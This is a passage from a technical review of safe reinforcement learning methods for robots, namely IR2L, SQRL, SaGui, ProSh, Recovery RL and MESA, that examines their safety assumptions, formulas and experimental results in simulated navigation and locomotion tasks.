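This analysis applies to the printed formula, and the code that Grbic and Risi released may treat negative progress differently. The formula is probably not a simple misprint, because *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), the final report of the US defence research project that funded IR2L, repeats it in the same form. In the experiments, the trained instinct network did steer the agent around hazards. If the code matches the formula, the network may never have learned to exploit the loopholes. The helper nearly always heads for the goal, so most early collisions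 would have happened while the agent was making progress and would have incurred the full penalty. Anyone who builds the method from the paper alone should still change the formula first.

### The tests in Safety Gym

Grbic and Risi tested IR2L in a modified version of Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated environments for research on safe exploration. The agent is a dot that can turn and drive forward or backward on a flat surface. It can cross the hazard zones, which are marked by blue circles, but each step inside one counts as a collision. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

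Pre-training uses the Goal task, in which the agent has to reach a green cylinder that moves to a new place each time the agent gets there. The map for training the instinct network has 24 hazard zones in a dense grid around the starting point, so that the agent runs into them often.

The two target tasks ask for different behaviour:

- In Buttons, the agent has to press the correct one of four buttons, after which another button becomes the correct one. Eight hazard zones are in random places.
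- In Push, the agent has to push a box to a goal. It starts to the left of a grid of 20 hazard zones, while the box and the goal are on the right, so it has to get through the grid first.

In the original Safety Gym, the agent detects the goal and the correct button with the same sensors, so a policy trained on the Goal task could have solved the Buttons task without learning anything new. Grbic and Risi gave the two objects separate sensors, which makes Buttons a fairer test of learning.

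Grbic and Risi compared IR2L with two baselines that have no instinct network. One policy started the target task with random weights. The other was a single policy that had first trained on Goal with hazards. This pre-trained baseline is the more informative comparison because it also had a chance to learn about hazards beforehand. All the policies, including the one under IR2L, lost reward for each collision, 1 point on Buttons and 10 on Push. Grbic and Risi chose these penalties to suit the baselines.

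Each method was trained ten times on each target task, for 300 rounds of about 215 episodes. On Buttons, IR2L had a median of 608 collisions per training run. The pre-trained baseline had many more, and the random baseline had the most. On Push, IR2L avoided the hazards almost completely, while both baselines had large spikes in collisions. The pre-trained baseline had learned some caution, but nothing stopped its exploration noise from pushing it into the dense grid.

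Task performance fell only slightly. With collisions left out of the score, the agent with the instinct network did slightly worse than the baselines in 50 test episodes on Buttons because it moved more carefully. During training, it also sometimes got stuck when hazards blocked the way to the correct button. On Push, the median scores were similar for all three methods. The pre-trained baseline did better in some episodes, probably because driving to a goal is useful practice for pushing a box to one.

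If the ten runs were as long as the main experiment, 608 collisions amount to about one in every hundred episodes, or one in every 106,000 steps. With a random policy, MLIN's instinct network let the agent into a no-go zone about once in every 24 to 120 steps, depending on how much exploration Grbic and Risi counted. The maps are too different for an exact comparison, and the IR2L figure covers a whole course of learning, during which the policy also learns from penalties to avoid danger. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that IR2L's instinct network works much better with a policy it wasn't trained with.

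For a real robot, though, 608 collisions would be far too many, and the practice would take far too long. At an assumed ten steps per second, 300 rounds would take about 75 days of continuous driving. IR2L makes each step of learning safer but does not reduce the number of steps the policy needs.

The absolute counts are also hard to compare with results from other work. Grbic and Risi quote the standard Safety Gym benchmark, where ordinary methods average 200 collisions per episode on Buttons and methods that limit the expected cost average 25. In the collision plots that Pilly reprints, the axis marks for Buttons go up to 60,000. Over 64,500 episodes, that means even the worst baseline run had only about one collision per episode. A policy learning without protection would then be some twenty times safer than the benchmark methods that limit the expected cost, which is hard to believe if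 the tasks were equally dangerous. One likely reason is that Grbic and Risi counted only the hazard zones, not the benchmark's other obstacles. They warn that their version of Push differs significantly from the standard one and that the numbers are "not perfectly comparable", and the same caution seems right for Buttons.

The comparison within each task is more reliable, since all three methods faced the same hazards. But Grbic and Risi don't say whether each of the ten runs used a newly trained instinct network. If all ten shared one, the results show how reliably that network protects different untrained policies, but not how often pre-training produces an equally good network. The experiments also left out MLIN, safety critics and all the methods that limit expected cost, so they can't show how much safety, if any, the method loses by giving up the outer loop.

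### Hazards have to look the same in every task

An instinct network trained on one task can help on another only if it recognises the hazards there. Grbic and Risi assume that the tasks differ only in their rewards, that the set of unsafe states stays the same, and that hazards produce the same observations everywhere.

In Safety Gym, a hazard zone looks the same to the agent in Goal, Buttons and Push, whatever else is on the map, because the agent has a separate ring of 16 distance sensors for each kind of object. The hazard ring responds only to hazard zones, and each reading runs from 0, when no hazard is visible, to 1, when the agent is right next to one. A robot with a camera would first have to work out which parts of the picture are dangerous, possibly in different light or from a different angle. An instinct network that had learned to avoid parked cars would not necessarily avoid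 a cyclist.

The assumption still allows the hazards' positions to change, and these tests vary them, whereas the zones in MLIN's tests never moved. The instinct network trained on one fixed grid of hazards. Because the agent also observes where the centre of the map is, the network could in principle have memorised that grid. Memorising it would have helped little on Buttons, where the zones are in new places in every episode, so the low collision count there is good evidence that the network learned to use the hazard sensors.

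An instinct network that recognises a hazard may still fail to avoid it if the agent's body has changed. A robot carrying a heavy load needs more distance to stop, so a network trained without the load might react too late, even if the hazard looks the same. Grbic and Risi used the same simulated body for all the tasks, so they didn't test this.

### Mistakes have to be harmless somewhere

IR2L still needs collisions to train its safety component, but it moves them to a place where they do no harm. Grbic and Risi, who give a simulator as an example, expect many collisions while the instinct network is learning. They don't report how many happened during this training.

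The case for the safety of a robot that will work in the real world then depends partly on the quality of the simulator. If real wheels slip more than simulated ones, the instinct network has learned the wrong braking distance, and it cannot correct the mistake because its weights stay frozen during the target task. Only the policy can learn from the 608 collisions, through the penalty in its reward.

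The project that funded IR2L also worked on a safety component that keeps adapting after it leaves the simulator. Pilly describes a reflex module that stores short emergency manoeuvres, found in simulation, for many kinds of emergency. When a similar emergency is about to happen, the module starts a quick new search from the stored manoeuvre, on the grounds that a simulation never matches reality exactly. This requires the module to predict the emergency. Pilly reports promising results in Atari games, but they depended on assuming an ideal predictor, and he says that reliable prediction needs more research. IR2L's instinct network doesn't have to predict emergencies explicitly, because it learns from reward which overrides keep the agent safe, but it can't adjust to a world that differs from its simulator.

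### The driving test that was planned

Grbic and Risi said their immediate next step was a version of IR2L for CARLA, an open driving simulator. It would have been a much harder test of both assumptions, because the dangers in traffic take many forms and most of them move. Pilly's report, published in September 2022, more than a year after the IR2L paper, still listed self-driving as future work for the method.

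The wider project built a driving system for CARLA from several of its components. According to Pilly, the system performed about 25% better than conventional systems trained on single tasks and learned about 7.5 times as efficiently. Neither figure measures the number of collisions during learning.

No driving results for IR2L seem to have appeared since then, and no other group seems to have published a replication. The evidence for the method still comes from one group's experiments with one simulated body and two target tasks.

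## Pre-training a safety critic or a safe guide before the target task

IR2L's instinct network has to recognise danger and produce a movement that avoids it, while a safety critic only has to recognise danger. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train such a critic where failures are acceptable, then use it to limit a policy's actions on the target task. They call the method SQRL, for Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning.

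The first phase could take place in a simulator, or on a real robot that moves slowly with a person standing by. The only safety information the method needs is a label $I(s)$, which is 1 if the state is a failure (for example, the robot has fallen or dropped an object) and 0 otherwise. It's easy to recognise that a robot has fallen but much harder to write down in advance which movements will make it fall, so the critic has to learn them.

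### The critic's estimate

The label alone comes too late to prevent anything, so the critic has to carry the warning back to earlier states. For a policy $\pi$, its estimate should satisfy

$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. An equation of this kind, which expresses the value of one step through the value of the next, is a Bellman equation. If the agent has already failed, the estimate is 1. Otherwise it is the average estimate for the next step, scaled down by the discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. To train the network, the algorithm takes recorded steps, works out the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, and moves the network's output toward the result. The states just before a fall get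 high estimates first, then the states before those.

The default discount of 0.7 is low, which makes the critic short-sighted. If a fall is certain, the critic's estimate is 0.7 when the fall is one step away, 0.49 at two steps and 0.08 at seven, which is below the default safety threshold of 0.1.

The safety critic's estimate can also be far lower than the chance of failing during an episode. If a robot has a 1% risk of falling at every step, the equation gives an estimate of about 0.02, far below the threshold, but a fall is 99% likely over 500 steps, the length of an episode for SQRL's walking robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in shields that look only one or a few steps ahead. Its critic estimates the probability that a whole option, a sequence of actions the agent selects as a unit,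 will finish safely. In navigation tests, this critic made training considerably safer than a step-by-step shield did, with equal task performance.

### Masking risky actions

SQRL uses the critic to remove actions whose estimate is above the threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\le\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

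Suppose a walking robot's policy takes a short step with probability 0.2, a normal step with 0.3 and a long stride with 0.5, and the critic's estimates for these actions are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.1 excludes the long stride. The other two keep their relative proportions, so the masked policy $\bar\pi$ takes the short step with probability 0.4 and the normal step with 0.6.

Real robots have infinitely many actions, so SQRL draws a handful from the policy, discards the risky ones and picks from the rest. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot, which then earned little reward for the rest of the episode. SQRL therefore has no separate recovery policy, unlike Recovery RL, which the next section covers.

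An action that passes the mask goes through unchanged, whereas MLIN nearly always mixed in a movement from its instinct network.

### Why the critic learns from the policy it constrains

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Stepping onto a narrow bridge is safe for a careful walker but dangerous for a reckless one, so the critic's risk estimate must be based on some policy for the later steps.

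The critic becomes too pessimistic if it is trained on everything the agent has done so far. SQRL's policy learns with soft actor-critic, which stores past steps and reuses them many times, and these include the agent's first, nearly random attempts. Suppose the robot takes a careful step, and an early policy then has a 40% chance of falling at the next one. The critic would rate the careful step at $0.7\times0.7\times0.4\approx0.20$ and the mask would block it, even though the danger came from the step after it. If a constrained policy with a 5% risk had acted next, the estimate would have been about 0.02.

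The critic must still be trained on examples of danger, so Srinivasan and colleagues use episodes run by the masked policy, which the critic itself constrains. During pre-training they prefer actions with estimates just below the threshold, because those actions show where the boundary between safe and unsafe actually is.

Their implementation differs in that it draws the next action $a'$ from the unmasked policy when computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. At the start of training, the critic predicts failure for almost every action, so the mask would reject most of the safe actions too. The unmasked policy takes more risks, so the finished critic is probably somewhat more pessimistic than it should be in theory.

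### One loop in the first phase

SQRL's pre-training alternates between the policy and the safety critic. The policy acts for a while and learns the pre-training task, then the masked policy runs a few episodes and the critic learns from them. SQRL therefore trains its safety component and its policy jointly, but in a single loop on a single task. The training is sequential only in that pre-training comes before the target task.

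Pre-training could save many steps. On a two-dimensional navigation task, it took 50,000 steps, a little over 1% of what MLIN used for one generation on its own flat map. This comparison is rough because the tasks and learning algorithms differ. Pre-training took 500,000 steps for the walking robot and a million for a robot hand. As with IR2L, pre-training does not measure how well a policy will later learn a new task under the critic's protection.

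### Fine-tuning on the target task

IR2L starts the target task with a random policy, whereas SQRL starts with the pre-trained one and adapts it. Every action still has to pass the mask. The policy's objective also gains a safety term:

$$r_{\text{target}}(s,a)\;+\;\text{a bonus for varied actions}\;+\;\nu\,\big(\epsilon-Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big)$$

With a threshold of 0.1, an action rated 0.25 loses $0.15\,\nu$, and one rated 0.02 gains $0.08\,\nu$. The algorithm raises the weight $\nu$ while the policy proposes actions rated above the threshold and lowers it when the policy proposes safe ones, so nobody has to search for the right penalty.

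The policy learns from this term which of its proposals were bad, without having to fall. The soft actor-critic policies that Gadipudi and colleagues trained behind a filter lacked this signal. Srinivasan and colleagues' pseudocode leaves the critic unchanged during fine-tuning, but elsewhere they describe a safety layer that adapts along with the policy.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\epsilon$. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

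1. The critic gives the true discounted probability of failure for every state and action it has experienced.
2. An action that can lead directly to an unsafe state does so with a probability above $\epsilon$. Smaller risks don't exist.
3. The pre-training data covers all the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
4. Every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state.

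Together these make the problem all-or-nothing. An exact critic gives a high estimate to any action that could cause a failure at the next step, the mask removes it, and a safe alternative always exists. (Strictly, the discount means that the risk has to exceed $\epsilon/\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, about 0.14 at the default settings, before the mask is sure to remove the action.)

The third assumption is the most likely to fail, because the target task is deliberately different. A robot that practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then has to reach 0.4 will swing its legs in ways that the critic has no data on. The critic still outputs a risk estimate for these movements, with no indication that it is a guess. The robot falls if the estimate is too low, but if it is too high, the mask blocks a harmless movement and the agent never gathers the experience that would correct the critic. Changed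 physics can also make the estimates wrong in familiar states, because the critic learned them under the old physics. Srinivasan and colleagues name unfamiliar inputs as a subject for future work.

One direct way to address the coverage problem is to treat the unknown as dangerous until data shows it is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model of the environment while the agent explores and computes a shield from it. The shield adapts as the estimates become more precise, but it can be over-cautious at first, which restricts the agent's exploration.

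The first assumption, an exact critic, can't hold literally for a neural network either. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) independently tests SQRL's learning rule on a simple system whose true safe states are known. The rule largely found those states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold. Tuning the threshold on the target task risks failures there, so Srinivasan and colleagues tune it during pre-training and must assume that the same value suits both tasks. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that two other families of learned critics have a related problem: their scores don't inherently correspond to the probability of staying safe, which makes it hard to trade safety against performance precisely.

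The second assumption also fails in practice, because small risks are common. For the robot with a 1% risk per step, the mask allows each step even though the risks add up.

The fourth is weaker than it sounds because, as printed, it requires only some chance of reaching another safe state. A stumbling robot that will fall with 95% probability whatever it does would satisfy it, yet the mask would block every action. The appendix states the condition the method needs, which is that at least one action has an estimate below the threshold. Physical robots can violate this after a delay, as in Ju and colleagues' example of the scuffed foot, and a critic with a discount of 0.7 may not react until it is too late.

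### What SQRL achieved in 2020

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent crosses a flat map while noise disturbs its movements. A narrow bridge leads straight to the goal between two lava pits, and a longer route goes around them. In the second, a four-legged robot learns to walk faster than in pre-training, or on a surface with 25% more friction. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand has to turn a cube further than it did before without dropping it.

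Srinivasan and colleagues trained all the competing methods in the same two phases. Because the unconstrained agent, plain soft actor-critic, was also pre-trained, comparing it with the agent that has a safety critic shows how much the critic adds to pre-training alone.

| Task | SQRL | Unconstrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Map with lava pits | fell about 1% of the time | also solved the task, but wasn't safe while learning |
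| Walking robot | fell about 5% of the time | fell about three times as often |
| Cube rotation | fewest drops of all methods | more drops, but better at the task |

The walking robot also learned faster and more steadily with the critic. Without it, performance dropped sharply whenever the agent tried a new policy that made the robot fall, which ended the episode early. Here safety and learning helped each other, because the robot collects more useful data while it stays upright.

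In the cube task the safety policy was overly cautious. The larger rotation takes the hand into positions that the critic's pre-training may not have covered, which could explain the caution. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

In the map task, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. An engineer can thus use the threshold to set how much risk to accept, at least between these two values.

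A 5% fall rate is good by comparison, but it still means many falls, at least 50 over the 500,000 steps of fine-tuning if the rate refers to episodes. The robot could also already walk when fine-tuning began, so the experiments don't show that the critic could protect a policy with random weights, which is the case IR2L was built for.

More recent work keeps the pattern of pre-training and protected fine-tuning but changes the protection. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for real-world manipulation, uses a learned world model to predict cost several steps ahead and replaces an action with one from a recovery policy if the predicted cost is too high. *SLowRL* (2026) restricts learning to low-rank changes to the policy's weights. In tests with a deliberately fragile trotting policy, ordinary fine-tuning led to an average of 14.25 failures, and a safety mechanism reduced this to 7.5. The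 restricted updates caused none in four runs. This suggests that some falls happen because weight updates damage a working policy, which masking actions doesn't prevent.

### A safe guide in place of a critic

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão et al., 2023) transfers a complete policy instead of a critic. It trains a safe guide, SaGui, in a controlled environment that supplies safety costs but no task reward. The guide instead earns reward for the distance it moves at each step, subject to a limit on expected cost, so it learns to explore widely while staying reasonably safe.

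The guide observes only what matters for safety, such as the positions of hazards, so it can't come to rely on goal sensors, as IR2L's instinct network might have done. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that meets the cost limit in training also meets it in the target task, provided that those safety observations are enough to predict costs in both settings and the limit in the target task is no stricter than in training. The result covers only the guide's own behaviour, and a second policy, the student, still has to learn the task.

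The student starts each episode in control. At the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student learns from both policies' data and earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would probably choose. The weight of this bonus rises while the student is unsafe and falls as it becomes safer, so the student can eventually act without the guide's help and choose different actions from it.

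Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed schedule in which the guide acts often at first and gradually less. This worked less well and failed to keep the agent within the cost limit in the two harder environments. Their tests of each component show why the student needs some practice of its own. When all the data came from the guide, exploration was safe but the student didn't find a safe and optimal policy. The student did learn a safe policy from its own data alone, but it broke the cost limit early in training.

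In three navigation environments, with ten runs each, SaGui with the switching rule was one of two methods that stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The other had an expert that already knew the target task. Two baselines started from a policy pre-trained the same way as the guide, but this did little to improve safety and sometimes made learning worse. Pre-training alone therefore isn't enough. SaGui also keeps its guide available during the target task, and SQRL keeps its critic.

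In these results, however, an agent counts as safe if it stays within a cost limit. The appendix of *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* gives limits of 5, 8 and 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, where each unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. By that standard, even the unprotected agents in the IR2L experiments, with about one collision per episode at most, would have counted as safe, although the tasks differ. The switching rule depends on this tolerance because the guide intervenes only after something has gone wrong. The rule therefore suits a robot that may bump into a few obstacles, but not one whose first mistake could be a fall down the stairs.

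Yang and colleagues don't count the guide's training steps or accidents. They argue that one guide can serve many target tasks, so the steps and accidents are spread across those tasks. This is reasonable as long as the later tasks have the same kinds of hazards as the one the guide was trained on. Yang and colleagues warn that a change in the cost function can make the guide's knowledge useless.

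### A safety bound that allows for critic errors

SQRL's theorem applies only if the critic is exact. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) proves a bound that includes the critic's error. Its method gives the agent a risk budget $x$, the expected future cost that it may still incur. A backup critic estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action, and a backup policy supplies the action that seems safest.

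If the policy's mix of actions would exceed the budget on average, ProSh's shield blends in just enough of the safest action, its backup, to meet the budget, rather than masking actions one by one. Suppose the proposed mix has an expected cost of 8, the backup action has an expected cost of 2 and the budget is 5. Leaving the discount aside, the shield uses the backup action half of the time, since $0.5\times8+0.5\times2=5$. This permits occasional risks that a fixed threshold would forbid, but as with any limit on an average, single episodes can still go badly.

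If $\Delta$ is the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions, the expected cost of a shielded policy that starts with budget $x_0$ is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount for costs. The experiments used $\gamma_c=0.995$, so the second term is $400\,\Delta$. Most of the cost limits were 10. An error of 0.025 at a single point would be enough to add another 10, on a scale where the discounted cost can reach 200. The critic would have to be accurate to about one part in 8,000 everywhere, including in situations that the agent has hardly ever met. Exploration noise loosens the bound further: by the paper's formula, making just 1% of the actions random adds up to 134.

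In practice ProSh did much better than these figures suggest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks with three runs each. It always stayed below the cost limit in the two running tasks, and did so after a few steps in two tasks that involve driving in circles. In the two goal-reaching tasks its average cost was near or below the limit, with some violations. The only other method that was consistently safe earned very little reward in the goal-reaching tasks. The theorem doesn't explain ProSh's low costs, because nobody measured $\Delta$.

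ProSh normally learns its backup critic alongside the main policy, so the bound is weakest at the start of training, when the critic is least accurate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy as future work. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains a safety critic with a backup policy, presents the critic's output as a practical safety estimate, not a formal certificate. ProSh could also use a backup critic computed in advance. Pre-training could make the bound tighter from the first step, but only if the critic is also accurate on the target task, which depends on whether its training data covered the situations the agent will encounter there.

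## Meta-learning only the safety critic, from recorded data

A safety critic trained on a healthy robot can be wrong about familiar positions once a motor fails. The robot still observes the same joint angles, and falling is still what counts as unsafe, but a stride that used to be safe may now cause a fall. *MESA* (MEta-learning for Safe Adaptation; Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses meta-learning to deal with this case. It trains a critic on logs from several environments, such as robots with different disabled joints, so that a short log from a robot with a new fault is enough to correct the critic. The outer loop updates only the critic. It doesn't involve the policy that will learn the task, and the agent takes no new steps while it runs.

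### A second policy that takes over

MESA borrows its way of acting on the critic's estimates from an earlier method by largely the same researchers. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train two policies. The task policy maximizes reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy ignores the reward and looks for actions with a low risk estimate. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the critic's estimate decides which policy acts:

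$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\epsilon\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the same kind of critic as SQRL's and satisfies the same Bellman equation. Suppose the threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a robot arm reaches for a milk carton in a crowded fridge. If the task policy proposes a fast grab with an estimated risk of 0.3, the recovery policy acts instead and might pull the arm back. A recovery policy can learn to pull back even if the task policy hardly ever proposes it. SQRL fails in that case because it can only choose among the task policy's proposals.

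The task policy then has to learn from a step it didn't choose. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the step as if the arm had executed the fast grab, but with the reward and next state that pulling back produced. The task policy thus learns that proposing the grab makes no progress on the task. When they recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed the task, because it kept proposing the same unsafe actions. The critic does learn from the executed actions, because it has to predict what they lead to.

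Both the critic and the recovery policy learn from a log of deliberate violations before the task begins. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested a task in which a simulated arm pulls one block out from among others without toppling them. There, leaving out the pre-training hurt performance badly, while switching off the later updates hurt it much less. A log of 1,000 steps was nearly as good as one of 20,000.

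Each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. On six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The methods compared included SQRL, which used the same pre-trained critic. On a real surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL scored three times as high, in three runs per method. However, methods with the same score can differ greatly in safety. For example, 9 successes with no violations and 99 successes with 9 violations both score 10.

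In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the environment did much better than one that learned to minimize the critic's estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors. MESA uses the simpler version without planning, although a change in the robot's body is likely to make the critic's errors larger.

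### Three phases

MESA assumes that the environments differ only in their dynamics, meaning how the state changes after an action. The unsafe states are the same in every environment, as in IR2L, but the behaviour that leads to them differs.

In phase 1, MESA trains the critic's weights with MAML's two loops. Each log is one task, and the loss is the critic's prediction error on that log. The inner loop takes a single gradient step. The outer loop can then measure the remaining error on any recorded step, without new episodes, so it needs far less experience than MLIN's outer loop. However, it measures only how well the critic predicts after adapting, not how many violations a policy then commits under the critic's protection or how well that policy learns.

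An invented example shows what the outer loop can add to ordinary training. Suppose the critic's estimate for a long stride is $0.5+uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are two of its weights. Half of the training robots fall after a long stride with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, depending on which joint is dead. The critic can't tell the robots apart, so its best single estimate is the average, 0.5. Setting $v=0$ gives this estimate for any value of $u$.

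Now consider a log from a robot that falls with probability 0.9. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared error changes the estimate to $0.5+0.08u^2$. With $u=1$ that is 0.58, still far too low, but with $u=2.24$ it is 0.9. If the new robot were one of the safer ones, the same step with $u=2.24$ would give 0.1. Both values of $u$ give the same estimates before the step, so ordinary training on the pooled logs doesn't favor either. The outer loop selects 2.24 because it minimizes the error after the step.

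The head start shrinks as the critic takes more steps. With $u=1$, the estimate comes within 0.01 of the right answer after about fifteen steps. MESA's outer loop prepares the critic for a single gradient step, but in phase 2 the critic takes 500 steps, or 100 in the navigation tasks. So either a real network adapts much more slowly than this example, or the benefit in the experiments comes partly from something other than speed.

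Phase 2 uses a log from the new environment that is 10 to 100 times smaller than each training log. The critic adapts to this log by ordinary gradient descent. The recovery policy, which has no outer loop of its own, also learns from it. A random policy has to collect the log in the new environment, so some violations happen before the protected learning starts.

In phase 3, the agent learns its task with Recovery RL while the critic and the recovery policy keep learning. For pole balancing and the two-legged robot HalfCheetah, the critic's discount is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.1, so the recovery policy can take over up to ten steps before an inevitable fall. For the four-legged robot Ant, the threshold is 0.3, which reduces this to up to five steps.

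Luo and colleagues expect the critic to be too pessimistic at first, because its estimates reflect the policies that produced the logs, which often violated the constraints (although violating steps are a minority in every log). They consider this an advantage, since the critic blocks too many actions at the beginning and fewer as it learns from the new task policy. But some safe actions may stay blocked because, as with SQRL's mask, the agent never tries them.

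In the printed pseudocode for phase 3, the task policy learns from the executed actions and the critic from the proposed ones, which is the reverse of Recovery RL. A critic trained that way would learn that a dangerous action is safe whenever the recovery policy had prevented it. This is probably a mistake, since Luo and colleagues describe the phase as working like Recovery RL, so anyone who rebuilds MESA should follow Recovery RL on this point.

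### Meta-learning against pooling

A critic trained on logs from many environments has an advantage even without an outer loop, so the logs alone could account for a good result. Luo and colleagues therefore included a baseline called Multi-Task. It trains one critic on all the training logs pooled, adapts it to the small new log with the same number of gradient steps as MESA, and then uses it in Recovery RL. Because Multi-Task and MESA use the same data and network, comparing them comes close to isolating what meta-learning adds.

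They ran five simulated tasks with five random seeds per method, and didn't test MESA on a real robot.

| Task | What differs between environments | Training logs | New log | Violations compared with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two navigation tasks | how the agent's actions move it | 20–25 of 10,000 steps | about 100 or 200 steps | slightly fewer |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | length of the pole | 20 of 20,000 steps | 1,000 steps | similar |
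| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | which joint has lost power | 4 of 400,000 steps | 40,000 steps | clearly fewer |
| Ant (four-legged runner) | which joint has lost power | 3 of 400,000 steps | 40,000 steps | clearly fewer |

MESA's overall claim is that it cuts violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, at about the same task performance.

Luo and colleagues attribute the small gap in navigation to the dynamics having little effect on which behaviour is safe, particularly in the second task. Steering away from a wall works whether the agent moves slightly more or less than intended, so one critic can be roughly right in every environment, and pooling is enough. A dead joint has a much larger effect on what is safe. The same push with a leg may be harmless on one robot and tip over another, so no single boundary between safe and unsafe fits all the robots, and a pooled critic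 starts its adaptation from a poor compromise.

This explanation is plausible, and the pole task gives it some support. The training poles were between 0.4 and 0.8 long and the new one was 1.0, yet MESA had little advantage. A new environment is therefore not enough for the outer loop to help. The safe actions probably also have to differ between environments. But nobody tested this directly by varying how much they differ while keeping the robot and the logs fixed.

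The comparison is also uneven because, according to the published settings, MESA's critic adapts with a learning rate of 0.001 and the pooled critic with 0.0003. Both use Adam, an optimizer whose step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so MESA's critic could move about three times as far in the same 500 steps. The higher rate makes sense for MESA's critic because the outer loop prepared it for that rate. But Luo and colleagues don't report trying it for the pooled critic, where it might have closed part of the gap.

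The pooled critic also trained on less data. Both critics had 15,000 rounds of training on the HalfCheetah logs. In each round, the pooled critic learned from 256 recorded steps, while MESA drew five logs and used 256 steps for the inner update and another 256 for the outer one. If those numbers apply to each log, MESA went through the 1.6 million recorded steps about 24 times and the pooled critic 2.4 times. MESA as a whole beat this version of pooling on two robots, but the outer loop may not be the only reason.

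Meta-learning helped most on two robots that had only four and three training logs, so few that a batch of five has to repeat some of them. This is also surprising, because meta-learning is supposed to learn from a distribution of tasks. It helped little on the navigation tasks, which had more than twenty logs. A handful of environments may therefore be enough if they differ in the right way, though with so few, the results could depend heavily on which joints failed in the training logs.

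### How much new data, and how new a fault

Luo and colleagues varied the size of the new log for HalfCheetah. MESA did about as well with 10,000 steps (ten episodes) as with the full 40,000. With an eighth of the full log, its performance degraded because the critic no longer had enough data to learn where the dangers were. They describe this test only for MESA, so it doesn't show whether the pooled critic would have needed more data. That comparison would have been useful, because a starting point tuned for quick adaptation ought to help most when the log is short.

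In another test, the training logs again came from robots with a dead joint, but the new robot's joints were only weakened, to between 50% and 95% of their normal power. MESA had far fewer violations than the pooled critic and did better at the task. Luo and colleagues read this as evidence that MESA's advantage grows as the new dynamics differ more from the old ones. The logs didn't contain weakened joints, but weakening isn't clearly a bigger change, since a robot with 95% of its power moves almost like a healthy one. The result does show that the meta-learned critic can adapt to a kind of fault outside its training data, at least on this robot.

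### When an outer loop is worth having

Research on meta-learning without safety constraints has often favoured pooling. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared three meta-learning algorithms with a policy that learned all the training tasks at once and then continued learning on the new one. In a platform game with up to 10,000 training levels and 20 new test levels, the pooled policy adapted best, ahead of Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. With a simulated robot arm that practised ten tasks and then had to learn an unfamiliar one, the pooled policy was as good as Reptile and much better than PEARL, which adapts by inferring the task from recent experience. Pooling was also simpler and took less computation.

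These findings don't necessarily conflict with MESA's. Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can tell apart immediately, such as lifting a block and pushing a button. A single network can store a different answer for each because the inputs differ. They distinguish such tasks from variations of one task, such as a change in friction, which most meta-learning research had tested. MESA's robots are variations of one task. Their sensors don't directly show which joint is dead, so the critic receives the same input from two robots that need different answers. A critic trained on pooled data can only average those answers, as in the example with the long stride, until the new log provides evidence of which is right.

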